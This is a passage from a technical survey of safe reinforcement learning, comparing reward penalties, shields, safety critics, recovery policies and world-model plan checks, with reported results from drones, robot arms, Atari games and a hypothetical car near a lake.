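Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared penalties with blocking on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so the reward for following the path encouraged it to cross the boundary. Without a penalty, it broke a limit on 83 per cent of training steps. Penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each violating step reduced this to 78, 67 and 75 per cent respectively. With penalties above 1, the drone failed to learn the task.

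They then added a safety filter, which simulated the drone's upcoming flight and replaced unsafe commands with the closest safe ones. Violations fell to about 0.2 per cent of training steps. The filter had an accurate model of the drone, so a learned gate might do worse. Each training step also took about five times as long with the filter, although the agent needed fewer steps.

The filtered agents also lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how the agents flew with and without the filter to see what the agents had learned on their own. The maximum return was 250.

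| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty for corrections, the agent came to depend on the filter and could barely fly the drone without it. With a penalty weight of 10, it flew equally well with or without the filter. But every agent broke the safety limits once the filter was removed, though less often when the penalty was larger.

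*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar dependence in a two-player version of the game Snake. Its agents used a deep Q-network with three convolutional layers, and a shield blocked moves that were likely to cause a collision. An agent rewarded for risky play and trained without the shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games. An agent trained with the shield but no penalty for blocked moves won 698. Two others, trained with shields of different strictness and a penalty of 100 for each blocked move, won 741 and 776. When the shield was on during the final games, all four agents won between 906 and 925.

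The paper suggests that agents learned less from the penalties than from real collisions because the shield acts some way before a crash would happen, which makes it harder to connect the penalty with the danger. It concludes that the shield must stay on after training. The agent trained without a shield learned to avoid collisions better, but it learned by colliding, which is acceptable in Snake but not on a lakeside road.

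An agent trained with penalties can learn its task well and still keep having accidents. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for touching the lava. Over five runs, the unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents did so only a few times. The shield calculated the risks from a complete model of the environment, and the lakeside car has no such model.

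Researchers disagree about whether a gate should also penalise the actions it blocks. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) note that some favour a penalty because it reduces the need for later interventions, while others consider it harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) tested such penalties on a simulated running robot and found that as the penalty for each intervention grew, the final policy became safer but earned less reward.

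For the lakeside car, combining a moderate penalty with a gate seems the better choice, since the car would learn to trigger the gate less often. A low number of blocked actions would still be a poor reason to remove the gate. At the trained Pong agent's rate of one attempt in 100,000 frames, a car making ten decisions a second without the gate would end up in the lake about once every three hours.

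## How does a safety critic hand control to a recovery policy?

In Pong, moving up was always a safe replacement for a blocked action, but the lakeside car has no single action that is always safe. Braking hard on a wet bend could send it sliding into the water, even though braking is usually sensible. The car may have to ease off, steer away from the lake and only then brake. Designers can train a recovery policy for these situations and use a safety critic to determine when it takes over.

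### Safe, critical and fatal states

A recovery policy can help only if it takes over in time. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by what could still go wrong:

- In a safe state, no single action can cause damage or put the agent in a fatal state.
- In a critical state, at least one action can, but the agent can still return to safety if it acts well.
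- In a fatal state, no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid damage. (Hans and colleagues call this state "supercritical"; some later work calls it fatal.)

A car moving slowly far from a lake is in a safe state. It is in a critical state on the stretch where steering left would take it into the lake, and in a fatal state when it is doing 80 kilometres an hour ten metres from the water. The handover should happen in a critical state, because it wastes time in a safe state and comes too late in a fatal one.

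A state can have a high reward even when damage is already unavoidable. Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a simulated gas turbine. A higher fuel setting brings more reward but also makes the turbine start to hum, and heavy humming damages it. Any reward below −1 counts as damage. At a fuel setting of 0.9 and a humming level of 3, the reward is 2.9. But the controller can cut the fuel setting by only 0.05 per step, and at high settings the humming keeps growing. Even if the controller cuts fuel as fast as it can, their equations give humming levels of 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2 over the next three steps, and rewards of 1.9, 0 and −3.6.

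Hans and colleagues therefore judged each action by the lowest reward the turbine would get if it took that action and then followed a recovery policy. They tried one recovery policy written by hand and another learned from 324 recorded steps. The turbine explored without damage under both, but it explored a smaller area with the learned policy, which was worse at returning to safety and so made more actions look unsafe.

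### How Recovery RL divides the work

Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, applies the same idea to deep networks and camera images.

1. **Stage violations.** Designers collect deliberate failures under supervision, as described earlier.
2. **Pretrain.** The safety critic learns discounted risk from these recordings. The recovery policy learns to choose the actions that the critic scores lowest, and ignores the task.
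3. **Propose.** The agent starts the task. A task policy, which cares only about reward, proposes an action.
4. **Check.** If the critic's score for the proposal is at or below the threshold, the agent carries it out. If the score is higher, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
5. **Learn.** The critic and both policies train on the new step.

The critic checks the proposed action at every step, so the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action the critic accepts. In a simulated maze, for example, Thananjeyan and colleagues saw the untrained task policy steer the agent straight toward the goal and into the walls, while the recovery policy kept pushing it away, so the agent bounced back and forth. Later, the task policy learned to steer around the walls, and the recovery policy was rarely used.

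A recovery policy can be model-free or model-based. The model-free version is a network that outputs an action directly. The model-based version uses a world model to predict the results of sequences of 5 to 15 actions, adds up the critic's risk scores along each sequence, and favours the one with the lowest total. Both versions did well in the navigation tasks. The model-free version did much worse in the block task, perhaps because the model-based version adds up several scores, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

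### Two records of the same step

Suppose the car's estimated values are 48.5 for accelerating into a bend and 46.1 for braking. It selects acceleration, but the critic rates this as too risky, so the recovery policy steers the car away from the water. The reward is zero and the next state has a value of 46, so with γ = 0.95 the target is 0.95 × 46 = 43.7.

Recovery RL records this step twice. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the car took, which was to steer away. The task policy learns from a record in which that action is replaced by the one it proposed, which was to accelerate. Its value for accelerating therefore falls towards 43.7, below the value for braking, and it learns to brake. With the true record, only its value for steering away would have changed, and it would have kept proposing to accelerate. In the block task, agents trained without this relabelling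 rarely succeeded.

Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately record each result under the action the task policy chose, even when the recovery policy acted instead. They do what earlier looked like a mistake because they treat the gate as part of the task policy's environment. In that environment, choosing "accelerate" at the bend turns the car away from the lake. This association no longer holds if anyone removes the gate, and it goes out of date whenever the critic or the recovery policy changes, which happens throughout training.

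For shields, Bista instead advises training the network that estimates the task's values on the action the agent carried out. Those values stay accurate without the shield, but something else, such as a penalty, then has to discourage the agent from proposing actions that the shield blocks.

### Mazes, blocks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored safety and with five methods that trained one policy to pursue both reward and safety. They ran each method ten times in six simulated tasks. One task was a maze that the agent saw only as images. For this task, the critic had 20,000 recorded steps, 3,466 of them with a violation.

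They measured performance as

(successes + 1) ÷ (violations + 1)

and on this measure Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation. The other methods often completed the task about as many times, but with many more violations. The ratio can hide a lot, though. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1. Thananjeyan and colleagues also chose the discount factor and the threshold to suit Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods, which may have put those at a disadvantage. (They did tune the other methods' penalties separately.)

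On the physical surgical robot, the agent saw overhead images of 48 by 64 pixels and had to bring the instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL did about three times as well as the next best method. It was generally safer and more successful than the two comparison methods, although each had only three runs. The agent that ignored safety made no progress from the harder of the two starting positions. Recovery RL also did better in a second task, where the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone.

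Thananjeyan and colleagues then checked which policy was in control when violations happened. The table shows the share of violations that occurred with the recovery policy already active.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given as numbers | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, seen as images | 72% | 58% |
| Block task | 95% | 98% |
| Block task with a moving arm in the way | 55% | 27% |
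| Surgical robot, seen as images | 0% | Not tested |

In the ordinary block task, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Some of these warnings may have come when a violation was already unavoidable, since the table counts a late warning as a failure of the recovery policy. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had missed the danger. Preventing those violations would have required a better critic rather than a better recovery policy.

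In the block task, with the discount factor fixed, the method kept violations relatively low and successes steady over a range of thresholds, while the results of penalty-based methods depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Stopping all updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance much less than skipping pretraining.

### Asking the task policy again

A gate can work without a recovery policy by drawing more actions from the task policy until one passes. *Learning to be Safe* draws several candidates at once, removes those that score above the threshold, and samples one of the rest in proportion to its probability under the task policy.

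The agent first trains where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and deliberately tries actions that score just below the threshold, where training the critic matters most. It then moves to a harder version of the task. Unlike in Recovery RL, the task policy also loses reward for proposing risky actions, so its own training discourages them.

In simulation, a four-legged robot with a safety critic learned to speed up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second and fell about 5 per cent of the time, a third as often as one without a critic. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it least often with the critic, but became better at turning it without one.

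The threshold mattered more here than in the block task, because it can determine whether an agent takes a risky shortcut. One agent had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits, with random noise in its movements. At a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and at 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge between the pits.

Resampling avoids training a second policy, but it can only choose among actions the task policy suggests. A recovery policy can choose an action that the task policy would almost never suggest. If 95 per cent of the task policy's choices are dangerous, ten independent draws contain no safe action 60 per cent of the time. A hundred draws reduce this to 0.6 per cent, but then a hundred actions must be scored.

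Thananjeyan and colleagues included a version of this resampling method among their five comparisons, with the same recorded violations and critic design as Recovery RL. Recovery RL had the better ratio in every task where they tested both. However, a recovery policy doesn't protect against a bad critic, because it is trained on the same critic's scores. If the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, either method can take that action.

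### When every action scores as dangerous

If the safety critic rejects every candidate action, *Learning to be Safe* takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In its experiments, these actions usually steadied the robot, though the robot then received little reward for the rest of the episode. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same rule when it can list every action, as Saunders and colleagues did in Road Runner.

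In Recovery RL, the safety critic checks only the task policy's proposed action. If it rejects that action, the agent carries out the recovery policy's action, whatever its risk score. The agent therefore always has an action to take, but the critic does not block recovery actions that are dangerous.

When every action leads to a certain crash within the horizon, the effect of picking the lowest score depends on what the score measures. A k-step probability is 1 for every action, so the choice is arbitrary. With discounted risk, the agent picks the action that delays the crash longest, which is useful if a person might step in. Neither score measures how severe the crash would be. A car that is certain to leave the road should brake as hard as it can, even if braking doesn't delay the crash.

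*Learning to be Safe* proves that its agent's discounted risk stays below the threshold, but only if the critic is accurate, its training data cover everything the agent will encounter, and a safe action exists in every state short of failure. In a deterministic environment, the last condition rules out fatal states, in which the agent has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. The speeding car will soon reach such a state.

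### Checking again between decisions

An action that is safe when the agent chooses it can become dangerous while the agent carries it out. At 20 metres per second, the lakeside car travels two metres between decisions. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) moved the safety critic into the fast loop that controls a robot's movements. The task policy still chooses a large movement, but the controller splits it into small ones and the critic checks each one. If the score of any small movement exceeds the threshold, the robot abandons the rest and the recovery policy takes over. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a reflex, which the spinal cord triggers without input from the brain.

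They compared Bresa with a recovery method that checked only the large movements. The first task was to steer a point past six obstacles, with a little noise in every small movement. In the second, a simulated robot arm pushed a peg through a maze by touch. Touching the walls was allowed, but a contact force above 30 newtons was a violation. These are averages over 12 runs:

| Task | Method | Successes | Violations |
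|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 120 episodes | Recovery only | 12.5 | 2.08 |
| Obstacles, 120 episodes | Bresa | 61.75 | 1.08 |
| Peg maze, 500 episodes | Recovery only | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Peg maze, 500 episodes | Bresa | 81.6 | 165.6 |

Bresa roughly halved the violations among the obstacles, but the larger gain was in successes. With the older method, nearly 90 per cent of the episodes there ended with neither a success nor a violation. In the peg maze, Bresa still exceeded the force limit in a third of its training episodes, which would be far too often for a fragile machine. After training, the best of the 12 agents had 196 successes and two violations in 200 runs.

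After more training in simulation, Zhang and colleagues moved this agent to a real robot arm. The agent completed all ten runs without a violation, even with added obstacles and a person pushing the arm with a stick. This result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a violation rate as high as 26 per cent.

The faster check needed different training data. A critic trained on movements sampled evenly across all sizes saw too few of the small ones it now had to judge, and it learned poorly. Zhang and colleagues added more small movements to the recordings. They also trained the critic on the part of each movement the robot had completed, which worked better in early tests than using the intended movement. The critic in the peg maze read 12 numbers for position, speed, force and torque, which sensors can supply very quickly. A critic that depends on a camera gets no new information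 between frames, so it could not react faster than the camera's frame rate.

### Training the recovery policy first

In Recovery RL, the critic scores the combined behaviour of two policies that both keep changing. Kiemel and colleagues avoid this by fully training the recovery policy before any task begins. Their simulated robot arm starts from random positions and speeds among moving obstacles, and learns only to avoid collisions. In one environment, the share of two-second episodes without a collision rose from 38 to 91 per cent. It could not reach 100 per cent because some of the random starts made a collision unavoidable.

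The recovery policy is then frozen and used to label data. The simulator places the arm in a random state, applies one random action, and lets the recovery policy act for 20 steps, or two seconds. If a collision happens at any point, the label is 1. A risk network trained on these labels estimates whether the recovery policy could still avoid a collision after a given action, which is close to estimating whether the next state would be fatal.

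The simulator could check this directly, but even a five-step check took longer than the movement itself. With the risk networks, all the computing took 9 to 19 per cent of the time available. *RECREG* (2026) also ties its gate to the recovery policy and contrasts this with Recovery RL's combined score. As its recovery policy improves, the gate lets more actions through.

Since the labels don't depend on the task, Kiemel and colleagues could use the same recovery policies and risk networks for two different tasks. In one, the arm had to reach a series of target points. In the other, it dropped balls into moving basketball hoops. The table shows the average time until a collision, compared with about three seconds for random movements without protection:

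| Moving obstacles | Recovery policy alone | Reaching | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station and asteroid on fixed orbits | Over 40,000 s | 423 s | Over 20,000 s |
| Balls thrown at the arm | 85 s | 69 s | 86 s |
| A person moving their hands | Over 40,000 s | 96 s | Over 20,000 s |

The arm reached 0.7 to 1.0 targets per second and scored 1.2 to 1.8 hoops per second. (The reaching figures are for the network that scores a state and action together, at the less cautious of two settings.)

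With thrown balls, the recovery policy itself seems to limit how long the arm can avoid being hit. The arm has no safe place to wait, so even when it only dodges, it is hit after 85 seconds on average. Near the person, the recovery policy alone could retreat and stay out of reach almost indefinitely, but the arm collided every 96 seconds when it was also performing the reaching task, so the weakness there must lie in the handover. The person's next target was random, and the task kept drawing the arm back towards them, so the risk network had many chances to hand over control too late. The same networks did far better in the basketball task, so how well a handover works also depends on the task policy's objective.

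Braking is a poor substitute for learned evasion. When Kiemel and colleagues used it as the fallback for random movements, collisions occurred after 14 to 32 seconds on average, always with moving obstacles. They also ran the reaching policy on a real arm in real time, but the program assumed that the space station and asteroid moved exactly as in training. The networks received positions and speeds as numbers, so none of these results include errors in reading camera images.

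### Weak recovery and unfamiliar states

A bad recovery policy can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that with a poor enough recovery controller, a simulated two-legged walker fell about three times as often as an agent trained without recovery, and hardly learned its task. A recovery policy that takes over from a competent task policy can put the agent in danger it would otherwise have avoided, so designers should first test the recovery policy on its own.

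The task policy also has to be able to learn. In a 2024 bachelor's thesis from Groningen, *Backup policies for safe reinforcement learning in Mario*, Folkers added a recovery policy to an agent playing Super Mario Bros. The underlying agent never learned to progress through the level, so Folkers could not measure what the recovery policy contributed.

A critic may also give a low score simply because it has never seen anything like the current state. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, hand over when either the predicted risk or the critic's uncertainty about it is too high. Their critic estimates the uncertainty of its logit as

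variance = β ÷ [ν × (α − 1)]

where the network outputs all three numbers and ν acts roughly as a count of supporting examples. Take a risk score of 0.1, with β = 2 and α = 3. If ν = 10, one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 0.07 to 0.13. If ν = 1, the range is 0.04 to 0.23, and a gate might reasonably hand over even though the score itself has not changed.

Shithil and Liu tested this method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot inserting a USB plug. It had 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than recovery methods that use only risk estimates, though they do not claim it can prevent every violation. Their recovery policy learned from recordings of a person steering the robot back from near-failures, so it never had to explore close to an accident. But a state unlike the critic's training data may also be unlike the recovery policy's. If the lakeside car meets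 ice for the first time, high uncertainty is a good reason to take control away from the task policy, but a recovery policy trained on dry roads may be unable to stop the car.

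## Can an agent score a whole plan before it acts?

On a wet bend, accelerating for a tenth of a second may be harmless if the car then steers away from the lake, and disastrous if it keeps accelerating. A network that scores one action has to assume what the car will do afterwards. A network that scores a plan, a sequence of future actions, receives this information as an input:

P(collision within H steps | current image, a₁, a₂, …, a_H)

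Up to the horizon H, the score no longer depends on a policy that changes during training. The agent can also compare several plans from the same spot before acting. It can't compare them all, because four actions and a horizon of ten steps give 4¹⁰ plans, just over a million. In model predictive control, the agent scores a sample of plans, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the next image.

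### A penalty for disagreement

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used plan scores for robots that have to collide in order to learn, and tried to keep the collisions slow. Their network takes a small greyscale image and a sequence of velocity commands, and outputs the probability of a collision at any point in the plan. (It isn't convolutional. The drone's images were only 16 by 16 pixels, and two fully connected layers of 40 units processed them.) The planner picks the plan with the lowest value of

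cost = task cost + P̃ × λ_coll × speed²

The task cost measures how far the plan is from the target speed, λ_coll sets the price of a collision, and P̃ is a deliberately cautious collision probability. To compute it, Kahn and colleagues train several networks, each on its own random resample of the data, and switch off random units while the networks make their predictions. The predictions tend to agree in familiar places and differ in unfamiliar ones. The formula adds this disagreement to the average:

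P̃ = sigmoid(mean logit + λ_std × standard deviation of the logits)

Suppose a plan has a mean logit of −3, which is a probability of 0.05. With λ_std = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.08, and a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 0.27. The formula uses logits because the sigmoid shrinks disagreement when probabilities are near zero. Logits of −6 and −10 are far apart, but both give a probability below 0.003.

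The collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, and the robot slows down wherever the networks' predictions differ. This works well for a drone that might bump into a pillar, but less well for the lakeside car, which would sink even if it rolled into the lake slowly.

In simulation, a drone had to fly past a single pillar at 0.5 metres per second. Without the disagreement term, it came close to that speed but had fast collisions during training. With the term, its collisions were slower, but weighting the term too heavily slowed its learning. To test whether general caution would work as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and worse at its task, while 100 made it safer but far too slow. Raising λ_coll didn't help either. The disagreement therefore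 seemed to carry information about the surroundings, at least with one pillar.

The results on real vehicles were more modest. A drone crashed less often with the disagreement term, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. A pilot took over just before each impact, and the program counted this as a collision. With the term, a radio-controlled car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second. The trained car avoided a collision in almost 70 per cent of its runs with or without the term. Each version had only two training sessions, each with about 15 minutes of driving.

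### Robots that label their own collisions

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *BADGR*, applied plan scoring to a ground robot, using a convolutional network. The convolutional layers turn the camera image into the starting state of a recurrent network, which then processes the planned actions one at a time. For each action, it predicts whether the robot will collide, whether the ground will be bumpy, and where the robot will be.

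The robot drove semi-randomly for 42 hours, detected collisions with a laser scanner or a motion sensor, and backed away after each one. These detections provided the labels, so nobody had to label images by hand, but a person sometimes had to rescue the robot, for instance when it flipped over.

In an urban test, the BADGR robot reached its goal in all 25 runs, while a robot that drove straight toward the goal reached it in five. A planner based on the laser scanner also reached the goal every time, but over bumpier ground. Off-road, that planner sometimes failed to move because it treated tall grass as an obstacle. BADGR had driven through tall grass during training, and its network had learned that some of it was passable.

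That dependence on experience also limits the method. With a network trained in one area, the robot crashed in every trial in another. After three more hours of training data from the new area, it succeeded in every trial. Training on those three hours alone mostly failed, so the older data still helped. A network trained on all 42 hours did work in three new places. The method assumes that collisions are acceptable and that the robot will experience every event it needs to predict. A 17-kilogram robot can bump into things for 42 hours, but the lakeside car can't collect its data this way.

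### Simulating the future inside a world model

BADGR's network goes straight from an image and a plan to a few chosen events. A world model predicts the agent's whole situation, in compressed form, and a risk estimator can then score each predicted moment:

1. **Encode.** A network turns the latest images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. **Roll forward.** The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first planned action, then repeats this for each later action.
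3. **Score.** A small network estimates the risk or cost of each predicted state.
4. **Reject or replan.** If the total is too high, the agent hands over to a recovery policy or looks for another plan.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds such a check to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model of a game and trains its policy inside it. Before each move, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, which begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's policy. A safety critic then estimates the cost beyond that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.

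The action goes through only if the share of futures without a violation is at least

1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99

where 0.1 is the highest acceptable probability of a violation and 0.09 is an allowance for error in the estimate. The shield therefore tolerates five bad futures out of 512. With six, a recovery policy takes over.

The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield on five Atari games. Each game has its own safety rules, such as not crashing the car in Enduro or not running out of oxygen in Seaquest.

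| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21 per cent (Enduro) and 97 per cent (Kung-Fu Master). A version of DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty in place of the shield did worse than the shielded version in all five games, and in two of them it had more violations than plain DreamerV3. But in Enduro, Rainbow had only 108,000 violations without any protection, so the choice of agent can matter more than the shield.

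Each figure comes from a single run of ten million steps, which makes the scores hard to interpret. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) tested an earlier version built on DreamerV2. It also reduced violations in Seaquest, from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040, whereas in the later experiment it rose thirtyfold.

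Even the best result in the table includes more than 10,000 violations, whereas the blocking network of Saunders and colleagues allowed none in Pong. One reason is that the world model, critic and recovery policy all start untrained, so the shield can do little early in training, when the agent's own policy is also at its worst. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from recorded or expert data instead.

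### Searching for a plan that is safe and useful

The Atari shield can only accept or reject the policy's actions. In *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), the agent searches for a better plan. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and uses a world model to predict the reward and cost of each sequence. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward; otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

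Huang and colleagues wanted almost no violations, but they couldn't set the cost limit to zero. A learned cost model often predicts a tiny cost even in a safe place, so the planner might have rejected every plan. In the camera-based tasks, they allowed a cost of 2 per episode. By their formula, a 15-step plan in a 1,000-step episode passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03, which leaves little room for error in the cost model.

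Planning before every action is slow, so they also built a version that trains a policy inside the world model in advance and does no planning while the agent acts. Most of their best-known figures come from this version. They tested it in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals, push boxes or press buttons without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with only camera images, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an older method with a world model, at 94.3 per cent lower cost. On a harder racetrack, also with camera images, its cost per episode was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for DreamerV3, but its reward was also lower, at 25.3 compared with 32.2. In a driving simulator that combined camera images with other readings, the car stopped to wait when the traffic ahead was dense and reached its destination in all ten tests, which used the same road it had trained on.

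These figures support training inside a world model more than they support checking plans on the spot. Where the two approaches differed, the results were mixed. Live planning earned more reward when obstacles moved. In the box-pushing task, the policy trained in advance learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, a trick the planners had difficulty finding.

### Searching only after an alarm

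Deng and colleagues showed, in the comparison described earlier, that dangerous plans are far easier to identify from predicted futures than from the current image. Their full system, Risk-Triggered Search, uses these predictions to correct an existing controller. It searches only when the predictions suggest danger, because planning at every step wastes computation when the original plan was already safe.

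Deng and colleagues freeze the controller and the world model and train only a small network on top, called a risk head, with the cross-entropy loss. A simulator labels each block of five actions by whether it led to a violation. The risk head learns from the latent states that the world model predicted for those actions, rather than from encodings of the images that actually followed, so its training examples contain the same kind of prediction errors as its inputs in use.

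When the controller proposes a plan, the risk head scores every block. If all the scores are below the threshold, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. If any score is above it, the system runs three rounds of search, with 128 candidate plans in each, and discards every plan that has a score above the threshold. It picks the remaining plan that is closest to the original. If none remains, the robot stops or takes the least risky candidate, depending on the task.

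If the alarm doesn't go off, the system can skip the search without changing what the robot does. The search picks the candidate closest to the original plan, and the original plan would be one of the candidates, so the search would choose it. In 1,968 paired runs, the robots took the same actions whether the system searched at every step or only after an alarm. Skipping the search saved 18 to 70 per cent of the computing time.

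The meaning of "closest" turned out to matter. If a plan heads straight for a wall, the nearest safe plan by ordinary distance is to stop, and the robot may stall there. Deng and colleagues therefore added a second term that penalises a change in speed:

distance = |new − old|² + (|new| − |old|)²

For a movement of length 1 towards the wall, the distance to stopping is 1 + 1 = 2. The distance to moving sideways at half speed is 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the robot goes round. In mazes, using this distance for the final choice reduced stalls from 2.1 to 0.7 per run. The share of runs that reached the goal safely rose from 72 to 76 per cent, but violations rose slightly, from 7.6 to 9.1 per cent.

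Deng and colleagues count an arrival as safe only if the agent reached the goal without breaking the safety rules. In one test, 203 of 300 runs by the unprotected controller reached the goal, but 89 of those broke the rules, for example by pushing into a wall and sliding along it. The table gives results for five simulated tasks. The last column shows a recovery method that uses the same risk heads but minimizes total risk instead of the size of the change.

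| Task | Controller alone: safe arrivals | Violations | Risk-Triggered Search: safe arrivals | Violations | Lowest-risk recovery: safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 75.5% | 21.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% | 74.7% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 8.5% | 84.5% | 50.2% | 37.8% | 50.5% |
| Unseen mazes | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 8.6% | 58.1% |
| Moving a cube | 97.5% | 2.3% | 97.9% | 1.1% | 94.6% |
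| Pushing a T-shaped block | 75.6% | 16.5% | 75.7% | 15.4% | 70.9% |

The search helped a great deal in the first three tasks, although the jointed arm still had a violation in more than a third of its runs. The lowest-risk method reduced this to 22 per cent with about as many safe arrivals, so staying close to the original plan isn't always better.

In the last two tasks, the search made almost no difference to safe arrivals. Retraining the controller with a risk penalty did better with the cube (99.0 per cent), and a search that ignored risk did better with the T-shaped block (77.9 per cent). The threshold was part of the difficulty with the block. One setting rejected none of 242 safe plans from the controller but caught only 3.5 per cent of dangerous candidates. A stricter setting caught 96 per cent but rejected 17 of the 242 safe plans, and safe arrivals fell by 1.3 percentage points.

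A case with the cube shows a problem specific to scoring whole plans. The robot was four steps from its goal and had a safe plan to get there, but the risk head rejected the plan because its later steps, which the robot would never have carried out, went out of bounds.

For the unseen mazes, the system uses the risk map described earlier. Deng and colleagues also tried an alternative that looked less demanding, in which the network learned which parts of the image to attend to. With extra training on altered maps, this network reduced violations from 47 to 30 per cent, but safe arrivals stayed at 53 per cent. The risk map reduced violations to 3 per cent and led to many more safe arrivals.

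### Is any plan still safe?

A search over plans can fail because the search was poor or because no safe plan exists. The latent safety filters mentioned earlier address the second possibility directly. They estimate something close to whether the robot is already in a fatal state, which Hans and colleagues called supercritical.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* adapts a method from control theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, to a world model. Each latent state z gets the value

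V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)]}

Here ℓ(z) is a safety margin from a trained classifier, positive in safe states and negative once a failure has happened, and z′ is the next state that the world model predicts after action a. The value is roughly the worst margin the robot will reach even with the best actions. Suppose the lakeside car is still on the road with a margin of 0.6, but its best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. Then V = −0.2, and the car will end up in the lake whatever it does. The filter should take over before the value falls to zero and choose the action with the highest value. Since training happens in advance, the robot doesn't have to search through plans while it moves.

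In the main demonstration, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm yanks the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down. The filter let a person steer the arm freely and corrected only the movements that would have caused a spill. In the paper's quantitative tests, the filter's warnings had an F1 score of 0.984, and it reduced failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an unfiltered policy trained on demonstrations.

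This filter can avoid only one kind of failure, which is fixed before training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by giving the filter an image of it while the robot is in use. During training, the filter uses images from the world model's data as examples of possible things to avoid. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a walking humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with a camera, a laser scanner or both. Its tests include a real robot walking around a bin.

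### Small errors and missing dangers

All these methods depend on predictions that become less reliable further ahead. With a perfect world model, 512 simulated futures would put Goodall and Belardinelli's estimate within 0.09 of the true probability more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But a learned model is slightly wrong at every step, and these errors can add up. An error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities at each step could change the final estimate by up to 0.15 after 15 steps and 0.3 after 30. Their theorem for learned models therefore assumes an error of at most 0.09 ÷ n per step when looking n steps ahead, or 0.003 for 30 steps. They call this a strong assumption and suggest that the model may need such accuracy only in states that matter for safety.

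The usual answer is to keep the simulated futures short. The Skittles paper stops them after 25 steps and starts each one from a real recorded observation. But a short horizon brings back the problem of late warnings. At 20 metres per second, the lakeside car covers 30 metres in 15 steps. If it can slow by 5 metres per second each second on a wet road, it needs 40 metres to stop. At 35 metres from the water, braking alone can't stop it in time, yet a 15-step plan at that speed ends before the shore and looks safe. A safety critic can estimate the risk beyond the end of the plan, as in the Atari shield. But the shield's critic learns from futures simulated by the same world model, so it may repeat the model's mistakes.

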